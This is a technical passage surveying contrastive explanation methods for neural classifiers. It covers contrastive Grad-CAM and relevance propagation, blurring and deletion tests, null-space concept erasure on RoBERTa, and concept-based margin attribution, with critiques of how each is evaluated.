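Gu and colleagues proposed *contrastive layer-wise relevance propagation*, which draws two maps and subtracts one from the other. For a zebra, it works like this:

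1. Start with the zebra's logit and propagate it back to the pixels as usual.
2. Take the same amount of relevance, divide it equally among all the other classes, and propagate that back to the pixels.
3. Subtract the second map from the first and set any negative values to zero.

Relevance propagation keeps the total relevance the same at every layer, so both maps sum to the zebra's logit and can be subtracted without rescaling. A second version of the method produces the opposing map by reversing the signs of the zebra's weights in the last layer.

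With either version, the zebra map highlighted only zebras and the elephant map only elephants, even in photographs of mixed herds. But the foil for the zebra is every other class, all counted equally. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their maps for similar classes are still similar.

Sixt and colleagues object that subtraction does not fix the underlying fault. In their example, a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were so similar that subtracting one from the other left almost nothing. The remainder can probably show which area of a photograph favours a class, because the erasure is slower in layers where each unit receives input from only a small patch. It is less likely to show which details within that area matter, such as those that distinguish two similar birds.

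Gu and colleagues also ran a removal test. They replaced the 9-by-9-pixel patch around each map's highest point with average pixel values and measured the average drop in the correct class's score across the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

| Method | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Ordinary relevance propagation | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive, all other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
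| Contrastive, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

They interpret the larger falls in score for the contrastive versions as evidence that these maps separate classes better. But the test measured only one class's score, so highlighting evidence the classes share would count just as much as highlighting evidence that separates them. Guided backpropagation had the best result on VGG16, although its maps barely depend on the class.

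### Starting from a loss or a probability

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) introduces the foil through the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Suppose a network correctly labels a photograph "spoonbill" and someone asks why it didn't choose "flamingo". The method treats "flamingo" as the right answer and computes the usual cross-entropy loss. It then finds the gradient of that loss at the last convolutional layer, which still preserves information about position in the image. Grad-CAM uses this gradient instead of the gradient of the spoonbill's logit. The resulting map highlights the spoonbill's neck, because flamingos have longer, S-shaped necks.

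The loss here is minus the logarithm of the flamingo's probability. Apart from scale, its gradient is the flamingo's weighted contrast from the previous section with the signs reversed. The spoonbill affects the gradient only through its weight in the average of the flamingo's rivals. If the probabilities are 0.90 for spoonbill, 0.05 for flamingo and 0.05 for heron, the spoonbill has 95% of the weight and the map is close to a map of the margin between spoonbill and flamingo. If they are 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45, the heron has 47% of the weight, so nearly half of the map explains why the network preferred "heron" to "flamingo" instead of why it preferred "spoonbill".

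Prabhushankar and colleagues tested the method on a photograph of a bull mastiff and a cat, which the network had labelled "bull mastiff", and used "bull mastiff" as the foil too. The map highlighted the cat. The weighted average also explains this result, because when the fact is its own foil, the gradient measures evidence for the other classes. Here that evidence was the cat, which lowered the network's confidence in "bull mastiff".

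In the same photograph, the map for "rather than a boxer" highlighted the dog's snout. But for most of the 999 possible foils, the maps were nearly the same and highlighted the dog's face, which distinguishes a dog equally well from a golf ball and a minibus. Naming a foil changes the map much only when the foil resembles the fact. The evidence for the method in recognition tasks consists of example images like these.

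Wang and Wang start the backward pass from the class's softmax probability instead of its logit, which gives the weighted contrast without the reversed signs. They also keep the negative values that Grad-CAM normally discards. Both methods come close to comparing two named classes only when those two classes together have most of the probability.

### The albatross and the fulmar

Wang and Wang illustrate their method with a photograph from CUB-200, an image collection covering 200 kinds of bird. Their network gave "northern fulmar" a probability of 0.731 and "black-footed albatross" 0.221. They drew an ordinary and a contrastive Grad-CAM map for each bird, then blurred the regions with negative scores in each map. These regions are evidence against a class, so blurring them should raise that class's probability.

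| Regions blurred | Albatross | Fulmar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.221 | 0.731 |
| Negative for albatross, ordinary map | 0.013 | 0.953 |
| Negative for albatross, contrastive map | 0.835 | 0.002 |
| Negative for fulmar, ordinary map | 0.041 | 0.952 |
| Negative for fulmar, contrastive map | 0.002 | 0.962 |

The albatross's probability fell almost to zero with the ordinary map for the albatross but rose to 0.835 with the contrastive map. For the fulmar, the two kinds of map did about equally well.

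The ordinary maps for the two birds were so similar that blurring had nearly the same effect with either map. It left most of the bird visible, and the visible parts favoured the fulmar. A map that hardly changes with the class will look right for whichever class the visible parts favour, so testing only the top prediction could easily hide the problem.

### Blurring tests on five collections of images

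Wang and Wang repeated this kind of test on photographs of birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars. They used only images in which the second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. For each of the top two classes, they kept either the regions with positive scores in a map or those with negative scores, and blurred the rest. They then measured the pairwise probability of that class against the other.

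Eriksson and colleagues repeated the test on the birds with their own code. They also blurred the same number of pixels for both kinds of map, so that differences in the area covered would not affect the comparison. The table gives the average pairwise probabilities for Grad-CAM.

| Regions kept | Whole image | Ordinary (Wang and Wang) | Contrastive (Wang and Wang) | Ordinary (Eriksson) | Contrastive (Eriksson) |
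|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive for top class | 0.71 | 0.752 | 0.845 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Negative for top class | 0.71 | 0.440 | 0.248 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Positive for runner-up | 0.29 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Negative for runner-up | 0.29 | 0.418 | 0.137 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

In the reproduction, keeping the runner-up's positive regions raised its pairwise probability from 0.288 to 0.461 with the ordinary map and to 0.759 with the contrastive one. Part of any such rise may come from the blurring, which hides some of the evidence that favors one species over the other. Comparing the positive regions with the negative ones helps separate the effect of blurring from the effect of the regions kept.

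In Wang and Wang's test on birds, the ordinary maps for the runner-up class were almost useless for telling regions that favoured it from regions that counted against it. The runner-up's pairwise probability rose to 0.406 when they kept only the regions marked as favouring it, and to 0.418 when they kept only those marked as counting against it. With the contrastive maps, the corresponding probabilities were 0.776 and 0.137.

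Ordinary maps did better on the other four datasets. On the food photographs, the runner-up's positive regions gave 0.669 and its negative regions 0.317, compared with 0.888 and 0.085 for the contrastive maps. Ordinary maps therefore contain some information about what separates two classes, but the amount varies a lot between datasets.

Wang and Wang also compared their maps by eye with those from mean contrast and max contrast. With 200 kinds of bird, the mean contrast map looked almost the same as the ordinary map, because averaging over the 199 other classes leaves little to subtract. Max contrast gave the top two classes maps that were exact negatives of each other, and left out the third class. Eriksson and colleagues saw the same patterns.

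### What the reproduction could not match

Eriksson and colleagues could not reproduce the look of the heat maps. Their maps had much larger negative areas, and in all the examples they show, the ordinary Grad-CAM map was more negative than positive, the opposite of what Wang and Wang had described. The difference may come from how each team coloured its maps, which the original paper doesn't explain in detail.

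They also found an error in the equation for one experiment, in which Wang and Wang changed every pixel slightly in the direction that a map indicated. The paper gave the limit on each change as 0.001, but the original team confirmed that they had used 0.003. The albatross photograph also has the wrong species label, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the maps, which depends only on the network's probabilities.

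The contrastive maps lost most of their advantage when one class dominated. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the blurring test on images where the runner-up had a probability below 0.1. The top class's probability was 0.985 before blurring. Keeping the class's positive regions left it at 0.981 with the ordinary map and 0.979 with the contrastive one. Keeping the negative regions lowered it to 0.442 and 0.351, respectively.

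They suggest that the many weak rival classes cancel each other out in the weighted average, leaving something close to the ordinary map. This matters when a network gives a wrong class a high probability, because the user will want to compare that class with the right one, however low the right one's probability. A map of the margin between those two classes would avoid the averaging.

The team also tried the method on a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into square patches and combines information across all of them. Grad-CAM relies on each position inside the network corresponding to the same position in the image, which a transformer may not preserve. Few of the maps made sense, with or without the contrast.

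Gradient-weighted attention rollout, which traces the flow of information between patches back through the layers, worked better. For a dish that could be pad thai or rice, the maps highlighted the noodles for one label and the rice for the other, and starting from the probability made them more detailed. As before, starting from the probability made little difference when one class dominated.

### Comparing a class with its closest rivals

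Finer-CAM, the method of Zhang and colleagues, explains the difference between two logits directly:

y_fact − γ × y_foil

The number γ controls the strength of the comparison. When γ is 0, the result is ordinary Grad-CAM, and when it is 1, the result is a map of the margin. The method doesn't need a photograph of the foil, because the classifier already contains the foil's weights.

By default, γ is 0.6 and the map averages the comparisons with the three most similar classes. With γ at 0.6, some shared evidence stays in the map. A feature that adds 2 to both logits, like word overlap in the earlier example, would still get 2 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.8.

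In a photo of a bird with a yellow neck and chest, ordinary Grad-CAM highlighted those yellow areas. The three most similar species also have yellow on their bodies. When each of them in turn was used as the foil, the highlight moved to a different part of the bird each time, first the wing, then the head, then the back.

The subtraction has to happen before the method discards negative values. Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting one finished heat map from another gave noisy results, because both maps had already lost their negative values.

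The foil can also be a phrase. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gave only a weak heat map for "red epaulets", the coloured shoulder patches on some birds. A map comparing "red epaulets" with "bird" located the patches accurately.

To test their maps, Zhang and colleagues masked the most highlighted pixels and measured the *relative drop*, the fall in the fact's probability minus the fall in the probability of its most similar class. When they masked 5% of the pixels in images from a collection of 525 bird species, the relative drop was 0.174 for Grad-CAM and 0.192 for Finer-CAM. The gains were modest but appeared on all three collections in their main comparison, and with two other methods in place of Grad-CAM. The standard deletion test, which tracks only the fact's probability as more pixels are removed, showed hardly any difference.

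Xie and colleagues address a different difficulty: a photograph may contain several objects. Their example shows two musical instruments, and the network's top five labels are cello, violin, acoustic guitar, banjo and electric guitar. Comparing "cello" with all the others mixes up where the cello is with why it isn't a violin.

The method first groups labels that often appear together among the network's top predictions. In this example, the cello and violin form one group, and the guitars and banjo form another. One set of maps shows which part of the image supports each group, and a second set compares the labels within each group. In the second set, the map for the cello against the violin highlighted the bottom of the instrument's body.

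A deletion test on 10,000 ImageNet photographs removed the pixels that each map highlighted and tracked the label's probability multiplied by one minus the probability of the rest of its group. A good map should make this score fall quickly, so a smaller area under the score's curve is better. The area was 0.0075 for separate Grad-CAM maps, 0.0072 for maps that compared each label with all the other top labels, and 0.0058 for the two-stage maps. In a small user study, people also matched two-stage maps to the right labels more often. However, the deletion test compared labels only within their groups, which is the same comparison that the two-stage maps make.

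### Whether the tests favour contrastive maps

Eriksson and colleagues object that all the tests in Wang and Wang's experiments score a map by probabilities, so it seems obvious that a map computed from a probability will beat one computed from a logit.

The objection is hard to answer for the experiment that changed every pixel slightly. When each pixel can change by only a tiny amount, it follows from calculus that following the sign of the probability's gradient raises the probability fastest, and following the logit's gradient raises the logit fastest. The results showed both effects, which mainly confirms that the changes were small enough for the calculus to apply.

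The blurring test is less circular because Grad-CAM calculates its weights from gradients, which describe the effect of tiny changes, while blurring half a bird is a large change. A coarse map based on gradients might not correctly predict the result. The test also used the pairwise probability, which isn't quite what the maps explain, although they are close when two classes dominate.

The blurring results support the claim that contrastive maps are better at finding what separates the top two classes, but they don't show that these maps are better explanations in general. Wang and Wang conclude that maps based on logits are better at locating the object, and that the choice of map should depend on what the user wants to know.

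Finer-CAM has a similar problem, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The relative drop compares the fact with its most similar class, so a map that uses that similar class as its foil directly optimises the score.

### Matching the test to the question

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, argue that no single test suits every heat map, because different maps answer different questions. They classify the questions in two ways. The *reference frame* is whether the question names an alternative, and the *granularity* is whether it concerns a single class or a whole group, such as all cars. For questions about one class with no foil, standard deletion tests already exist. They propose four more tests, which black out the highlighted regions in steps from 10% to 90% of the image:

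| Question | What the test tracks |
|---|---|
| Why a sports car rather than a convertible? | The difference between the two probabilities |
| Why a sports car rather than any other car? | The fall for "sports car" and the average rise for other cars |
| Why a car? | The average fall over all the car classes |
| Why a car rather than a truck? | The average fall for cars and the average rise for trucks |

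They ran these tests on four networks and three collections of photographs. A method called iterated integrated attributions, which combines gradients from several layers, performed best throughout. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, it scored 25.1 on the test for two named classes, against 22.6 for Grad-CAM and 13.5 for integrated gradients. Elisha and two of the other three researchers had helped develop the winning method.

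That method came only third on one of Xie and colleagues' measures, which penalises maps that highlight too many pixels. Elisha and colleagues treat this as a sign that the older measure is faulty, but a low rank for a method they favour isn't good evidence against the measure. They also have independent objections to it, such as its reliance on an arbitrary threshold for which pixels count as highlighted.

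The results also support the taxonomy less than one might expect. The four tests ranked the methods in almost the same order, so someone choosing a method could have used any of the four tests. And the researchers adapted every method to each question before testing it, for example by explaining the difference between two classes' scores. The experiment therefore compared contrastive maps with one another and did not test whether an ordinary map would have answered the contrastive question just as well.

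Their test for two named classes and Finer-CAM's relative drop share another weakness. Both use differences between probabilities, which can change even when the margin doesn't. Suppose the fact has a probability of 0.6, the foil 0.3 and a third class 0.1, and masking some shared evidence lowers the logits of both fact and foil by 4.5. The third class now has most of the probability, leaving the fact with about 0.06 and the foil with 0.03. The relative drop is 0.54 − 0.27 = 0.27, larger than any average Zhang and colleagues reported for masking 5% of the pixels. But the fact is still exactly twice as probable as the foil, so the masked region did nothing to separate them.

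A fairer test would use the margin or the pairwise probability, for a foil chosen before the maps are drawn. It would remove the same number of pixels for every map, and also remove randomly chosen regions to show how much of the change comes from damaging the image. It could also score each map against foils other than its own. If a map explains "this bird rather than a canary", removing the regions it highlights should reduce the lead over "canary" more than removing the regions highlighted by a map for another foil.

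Zhang and colleagues ran part of such a test. They varied the foil used to draw the map and measured the relative drop against the most similar class. The drop was 0.198 when the foil was the network's second prediction, 0.178 for the third and 0.174 for the fourth. Ordinary Grad-CAM, which uses no foil, also scored 0.174, so a map drawn for the wrong foil may be no better than an ordinary one.

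## Removing words and concepts and measuring the change between two classes

A heat map can show that a bird's wing separates two species, but not whether the wing's colour, pattern or shape made the difference. In text, a feature such as the gender of the person described may have no single location. An experimenter can instead remove a word or a concept, run the classifier again and measure how the balance between two classes changes. Jacovi and colleagues built their method for text classifiers around this kind of test.

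### Masking words and erasing concepts

The method removes a word by replacing it with a special mask symbol. RoBERTa was pretrained on text with some words masked this way, so a sentence with a masked word still resembles its training data.

Masking can't remove word overlap, because overlap is a relation between two sentences. For concepts like this, Jacovi and colleagues edit h, the vector of numbers that the network passes to its final layer. They use *iterated null-space projection*, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out* as a way to remove attributes such as gender. For a concept that is either present or absent, it works like this:

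1. Label many examples by whether they have the concept, and train a linear classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the label from h. The probe multiplies each number in h by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it responds to only one direction in the space of vectors.
2. Subtract from every h its component along that direction. The remaining vectors lie in the probe's *null space*, where its weighted sum is always zero, so it can no longer tell them apart.
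3. Train a new probe on the remaining vectors and repeat, until no probe does better than always guessing the commonest label.

One round of removal is rarely enough, because networks spread a concept over many directions. Ravfogel and colleagues started with word vectors from which a linear classifier could identify a word's gender association with 100% accuracy. Removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she", lowered its accuracy only to 80.7%, while removing ten learned directions lowered it to 54.4%. After 35 rounds, accuracy was 49.3%, about chance. But a small nonlinear network could still recover gender 85% of the time.

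The final layer of a classifier is linear, so it can't directly use nonlinear traces of a concept, but earlier layers can. A network might use word overlap in an early layer to detect that two sentences agree, and then pass on only that result. Jacovi and colleagues therefore warn that if erasing a concept changes nothing, the concept may still have mattered in an earlier layer.

### The direction that separates two classes

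The final layer has one weight vector for each class. A class's logit is the dot product of its weight vector with h, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. If w_f and w_g are the weight vectors of fact and foil, the margin is:

y_f − y_g = w_f · h − w_g · h = (w_f − w_g) · h = u · h

Here u is the fact's weight vector minus the foil's. The choice between the two classes depends only on the component of h along u, because changing h at right angles to u changes both logits by the same amount.

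If erasing a concept turns h into h′, the margin falls by u · (h − h′). The concept therefore separates the two classes at the final layer only if the erased part, h − h′, has a component along u.

Jacovi and colleagues add another step. After removing a word or concept, they project the vector onto u, which discards everything at right angles to it:

C(h) = ((u · h) / (u · u)) u

They then compute δ, the pairwise probability of the fact against the foil before the removal minus the same probability afterwards. A positive δ means that the removal made the fact less probable relative to the foil.

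The projection looks like the step that makes the method contrastive, but it has no effect on δ. The margin of the projected vector is:

u · C(h) = ((u · h) / (u · u)) (u · u) = u · h

This is the margin before the projection. Because the pairwise probability depends only on the margin, δ is the same with or without the projection. δ compares two classes, so the result is contrastive.

Suppose a classifier's h is (1, 2), entailment is the fact, contradiction is the foil, and u is (2, 0). The projected vector is then (1, 0), so the projection changes the second number to 0 and keeps the first.

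| | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight vector | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Logit before projection | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Logit after projection | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Entailment's logit is 2 higher than contradiction's both before and after the projection, so its pairwise probability stays at 0.88. But its ordinary probability falls from 0.88 to 0.67, because the projection removed evidence that entailment and contradiction shared against neutral. The logits of entailment and contradiction both fall by 2, and only the difference between them is preserved, although Jacovi and colleagues write that discarding the directions at right angles to u has no influence on the logits of fact and foil.

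Because δ can't measure the effect of the projection alone, they also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and add it up in both directions. In a model that predicts occupations from biographies, the divergence was 4.68 for paralegal with attorney as the foil, but only 0.53 for attorney with DJ as the foil. The direction that separates paralegals from attorneys probably contains little of the evidence for legal work in general, so projecting onto it makes other professions more probable. The direction that separates attorneys from DJs keeps more of that evidence. The divergence therefore reflects how much of the full output depends on what the projection discards, not what separates the two classes.

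### Results for natural language inference

Jacovi and colleagues first checked that their method could recover words they had planted in the training data. They then studied three features that often let models guess the right label without proper reasoning. Most tests used RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from many kinds of text. The model was 90.1% accurate on MultiNLI. SNLI, an older collection, takes its premises from photo captions.

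| Feature | Fact | Foil | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, erased | Entailment | Neutral | 0.433 |
| Word overlap, erased | Entailment | Contradiction | 0.006 |
| Hypothesis-only cues, erased (MultiNLI) | Entailment | Neutral | −0.031 |
| Hypothesis-only cues, erased (MultiNLI) | Entailment | Contradiction | −0.005 |
| Hypothesis-only cues, erased (SNLI) | Entailment | Neutral | 0.463 |
| Hypothesis-only cues, erased (SNLI) | Entailment | Contradiction | 0.505 |
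| Negation, added | Contradiction | Entailment | 0.195 |
| Negation, added | Contradiction | Neutral | 0.051 |

Removing word overlap has a very large effect on the comparison between entailment and neutral. A pairwise probability can't exceed 1, so after a fall of 0.433 the average was at most 0.567. On average, the model then gave entailment little or no more probability than neutral.

The 0.006 against contradiction is harder to interpret because it could reflect either shared evidence or saturation. Averaging the loss of margin, u · (h − h′), over the entailment predictions would show which. The experimenter already has all three vectors, so this requires no further runs of the model. A value near zero against contradiction and a large one against neutral would confirm that entailment and contradiction share the evidence. A rougher check is to compute δ only for sentence pairs where entailment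 and contradiction were already close.

The hypothesis-only concept covers everything in the hypothesis that lets a model guess the label without seeing the premise. Jacovi and colleagues trained a second model on hypotheses alone and counted the concept as present wherever that model was right. Erasing it had almost no effect on MultiNLI but large effects against both foils on SNLI (0.505 and 0.463). They suggest this is because SNLI hypotheses contain more information about the label. The two SNLI effects are too similar to show that the concept matters mainly for one foil.

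Erasing negation gave inconclusive results, and the researchers suspect that the concept isn't detectable in the last layer. Two of them instead rewrote 180 hypotheses by hand, adding a negation while trying to keep the meaning. For example, "The street is crowded" became "The street is not empty". These edits shifted the model towards contradiction, and the shift was larger relative to entailment (0.195) than relative to neutral (0.051).

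Some of the rewritten sentences make a weaker claim than the originals, since a street can be neither crowded nor empty. But a weaker claim is harder to contradict, so this flaw should have made contradiction less likely and can't easily explain a shift toward it. These edits also test the whole network, whereas erasure at the last layer tests only its final step.

Jacovi and colleagues also used masking to study mistakes. They treated the model's wrong answer as the fact and the correct label as the foil, then masked each word and each pair of neighbouring words in the hypothesis to find which had the largest δ. In their printed examples, the top-ranked word or pair for one of the foils was usually the same as the one with no foil. They take this to suggest that an explanation with no stated foil may have a hidden one.

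### Whether erasure removes only the concept

A large δ after erasure could also mean that the method removed more than the concept. For example, among MultiNLI pairs with complete word overlap, the correct label is entailment for 63.7%, contradiction for 29.6% and neutral for only 6.7%. A probe could therefore detect overlap partly by detecting evidence against neutral. That evidence is likely to be prominent in the last layer, just before the network outputs a label.

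Erasing the probe's direction would then reduce entailment's lead over neutral even if the network had never used word overlap. Jacovi and colleagues note that their result matches how often each label occurs with overlap. But we would expect that match under either explanation, so it doesn't favor one over the other.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned null-space erasure into a test of what a model uses. They showed that finding a concept in a network isn't enough to conclude that the network uses it. A probe given vectors from BERT, a language model, predicted with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for guessing. Yet erasing this information raised BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.0% to 94.2%.

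Their procedure has two controls. One removes the same number of random directions from the vectors, to show how much performance drops from losing information in general. The other gives the model the correct label for the erased property and retrains its later layers. If performance recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the drop.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. They compared null-space projection with two methods that remove far fewer directions. Mean projection uses the differences between the groups' average vectors, and LEACE uses a formula that hides a concept from every linear classifier while changing the vectors as little as possible. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.1% before any erasure.

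| Property | Method | Directions removed | After erasing property | After erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | Null-space projection | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Grammatical relation | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Grammatical relation | LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed part of speech | Null-space projection | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Detailed part of speech | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
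| Detailed part of speech | LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

With null-space projection, removing random directions reduced accuracy more than removing the property did, so we can learn little about grammar from the huge loss of accuracy. The other methods caused smaller losses, which removing random directions did not reproduce. For a third property, broad part of speech, removing random directions did not reproduce the loss from null-space projection either. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found that a single mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of null-space projection, and disturbed the other relations between words less.

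Jacovi and colleagues don't report a control that removes random directions. Their concepts have only two values, so each round removes one direction, and the damage is probably milder than in the table. Removing k random directions from a space of d dimensions multiplies the margin against every foil by 1 − k/d on average, so it wouldn't easily produce a large effect against neutral and almost none against contradiction. The possibility that the probe relies on the class itself is therefore a more serious worry than general damage.

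Training the probe separately within each class would reduce that worry, because the probe can't use the class to detect overlap when every example is an entailment. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly trained each probe on biographies from a single, randomly chosen profession, because gender might still be detectable among nurses after it had become undetectable across the whole dataset. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) draws the same distinction between erasing a concept across a whole dataset and erasing it within each class.

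### Gender and occupation

Jacovi and colleagues' second study used a RoBERTa model that assigned biographies to one of 27 professions with 87.5% accuracy. They erased gender and looked for the pairs of professions with the largest δ:

| Fact | Foil | Share of men (fact) | Share of men (foil) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | Attorney | 9% | 62% | 0.804 |
| Professor | Teacher | 55% | 41% | 0.225 |
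| Accountant | Psychologist | 63% | 37% | 0.108 |
| Nurse | Physician | 9% | 47% | 0.084 |
| Teacher | Poet | 41% | 53% | 0.072 |

These are mostly pairs of similar jobs with different proportions of men and women, which suggests the model used gender where little else separated the classes. The researchers compared a concept's direction with u to find which profession the concept favoured. The "male" direction favoured attorney over paralegal and accountant over psychologist.

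The fall of 0.804 for paralegals is too large for general damage to explain. If erasure only shrank the margin towards zero, the pairwise probability could not fall below 0.5. It averaged at most 0.196 after erasure, so the model now strongly preferred "attorney" for biographies it had labelled "paralegal".

Part of that reversal might come from how the method erases gender. Null-space projection sets the component along each gender direction to zero, but zero may not be midway between the biographies of men and women. If it were beyond the men's average, erasing gender would make a woman's biography look more typically male than most men's. *LEACE* (2023) includes a correction that keeps the average vector unchanged, which would avoid this problem.

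Masking names and pronouns, a second way to estimate the effect of gender, lowered the pairwise probability of paralegal against attorney by about 0.105, an eighth of the effect of erasing gender. The effect may be smaller because other words still revealed the person's gender, or because the erasure also removed evidence about the occupation. Erasure could do this if a probe trained on all the biographies used signs of paralegal work to predict that someone is a woman.

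For biographies labelled "attorney", masking names and pronouns had a slightly negative effect (−0.002) when "attorney" was contrasted with "paralegal", so these words had favoured "paralegal" on average. The two averages cover different biographies, so they need not be equal and opposite.

Masking also shows how naming a foil can change an explanation. The model labelled a medicine student's biography "physician", although the dataset's label was "surgeon". With no foil, the most important pair of words was "top medicine". With "surgeon" as the foil, it was "patients died". The change makes some sense, since surgeons study medicine too. It is less clear why the death of patients should point to a physician, so an explanation can reveal what a model relied on without making it look reasonable.

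### Concepts that separate similar images

Erasing gender or word overlap requires a label for every example. Researchers who study image classifiers often avoid labelling by extracting concepts automatically with *non-negative matrix factorisation*. This approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few fixed patterns, each multiplied by a non-negative amount. Each pattern is a candidate concept, and people work out what it means by looking at the parts of images where it is strongest.

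Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) used this technique in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*. They extracted six concepts for each of two similar dog breeds, "Alaskan malamute" and "Siberian husky". Both sets showed mainly noses, eyes and ears, so they didn't reveal what separated the breeds.

They then trained a linear classifier to separate activations typical of the two breeds, kept only those on the malamute side and extracted six new concepts. These included grass and the tops of human heads. To test the second of these, they pasted a person into 60 images that the model had labelled "husky":

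| Change to the image | Average probability of husky | Average probability of malamute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.377 | 0.203 |
| Person added | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| Black shape of the same size added | 0.342 | 0.189 |

Adding the person removed the husky class's lead over the malamute class, while adding the black shape left most of it in place. Covering part of the dog therefore can't explain the result. But the person came from a photograph labelled "malamute", so the cutout may have carried other signs of that class. Using people from unrelated photographs would be a better test.

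Herdt and Otero Baguer's linear classifier learns how the activations for two classes differ, but the network may not use all those differences. They tested this by moving the activations for one class towards those for another and checking whether the prediction changed. It switched to the second class for 79.5% of pairs in a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input, and for 34.3% in an ordinary network of the same design. These figures are for the best of ten step sizes. The second class was picked at random, so the results are weak evidence about pairs as similar as huskies and malamutes.

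*Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) compares two actual images instead. For a picture of a teapot, the method finds the most similar picture of a vase, lists the concepts that contributed to each classification and deletes those on both lists. This answers why the model output "teapot" for one image but "vase" for the other, which Miller calls a question with a surrogate. But deleting the shared concepts would hide any that favour one class because they are much stronger in one of the images.

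The study reports that more relevant concepts give shorter explanations. The concepts were sorted by relevance and divided into four groups, each with a quarter of the total relevance. The median explanation had about 17 concepts for the most relevant group and about 100 for the least. Much of this difference arises because it takes fewer large contributions than small ones to make up a quarter of the total. According to the paper's results section, image noise shortens explanations, but according to its discussion, noise lengthens them.

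A single concept may not be enough to explain a decision. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) search for the smallest sets of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction. They need no labelled images because CLIP's text encoder turns a description of each concept, such as "a photo of a harbour", into a direction. For some pictures of ships, the prediction changed only when they erased "bay" and "countryside" together.

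They call these sets contrastive explanations, but the prediction may change to any other class, so a set that changes it from "truck" to "car" counts just as much as one that changes it to "ship". Their results also depend heavily on how they erase concepts. For images that one network correctly labelled "car", the same search procedure found an average of 1,602 sets per image with one method of erasure, 167 with LEACE and 56 with a third method.

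### Splitting the margin among concepts

In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) divide the margin between two classes among automatically extracted concepts. For each class they studied, they extracted ten concepts from the last layer of activations in a ResNet-50 network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

Each concept i has a direction v_i, and an image contains it in some amount c_i. Integrated gradients scores the concepts by gradually raising all the amounts together from zero to their actual values. Along the way, it averages how fast the margin between the two classes changes with each amount. A concept's score is this average multiplied by c_i.

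In a standard ResNet, only averaging over positions and a linear layer follow the last activations. The rate of change is then constant, and the score simplifies to:

c_i (v_i · u) = c_i (v_i · w_f) − c_i (v_i · w_g)

Here u is again the fact's weight vector minus the foil's. A concept that points along u gets a high score, and erasing it with Jacovi and colleagues' method has a large effect on the margin for the same reason.

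The right-hand side splits the score into an effect on the fact's logit and an effect on the foil's. Suppose a concept adds 3 to the beagle logit, 2.8 to the English foxhound logit and 0.6 to the Rhodesian ridgeback logit. The concept then adds 0.2 to the beagle's lead over the foxhound and 2.4 to its lead over the ridgeback.

Visser and colleagues found this pattern in the network. English foxhounds look a lot like beagles, and the network often confuses the two. Several concepts had large effects on both breeds' logits, and these effects partly cancelled out. One concept that was important for "beagle" in general did little to separate the two breeds, and another favoured the foxhound. When the ridgeback was the foil, more of the concepts clearly supported the beagle.

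The total score is more reliable than its two parts because adding the same vector to every class's weights would change the parts but not the total.

Visser and colleagues tested the scores by deleting concepts and measuring the margin. In one version, they set a concept's amount to zero and rebuilt the activations from the remaining concepts. If the final layer is linear, this lowers the margin computed from the rebuilt activations by exactly the concept's score, so it mainly checks the arithmetic. Subtracting the concept's direction from the original activations is a harder test, because concepts can overlap and the rebuilt activations are approximate.

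The harder test deleted the two top-ranked concepts for 202 pairs of classes. Deleting concepts chosen by the contrastive ranking moved the margin in the expected direction more than deleting concepts chosen by a random ranking. The contrastive ranking's advantage over the ordinary importance ranking came mainly from concepts that supported the foil.

That advantage may come as much from the signs of the scores as from the foil. The ordinary ranking measured how much the prediction varied with each concept, so its scores were never negative and couldn't be used to identify evidence for the other class. A comparison with signed scores for the beagle logit alone would have been fairer, because it would have tested whether naming the foil added anything. The ordinary ranking may often be good enough for concepts that support the fact.

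Another test asked whether the top concepts were specific to the pair. For 12 target classes, Visser and colleagues chose foils that were progressively less similar, using the hierarchy of categories behind ImageNet. They altered the top two concepts and compared the change in the pair's margin with the change in a broader margin, such as all dogs against everything else:

specificity = change in pair margin / (change in pair margin + change in group margin)

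A specificity of 0.5 means that both margins changed equally. Specificity tended to rise as the foil became less similar to the target or the group became broader. It was lower for the beagle and the foxhound when the group was dogs or carnivores, so even the concepts that best separated these breeds were also strong evidence for dogs in general. The contrastive score ranks the available concepts by their effect on the margin, but it can't make a broad concept more precise.

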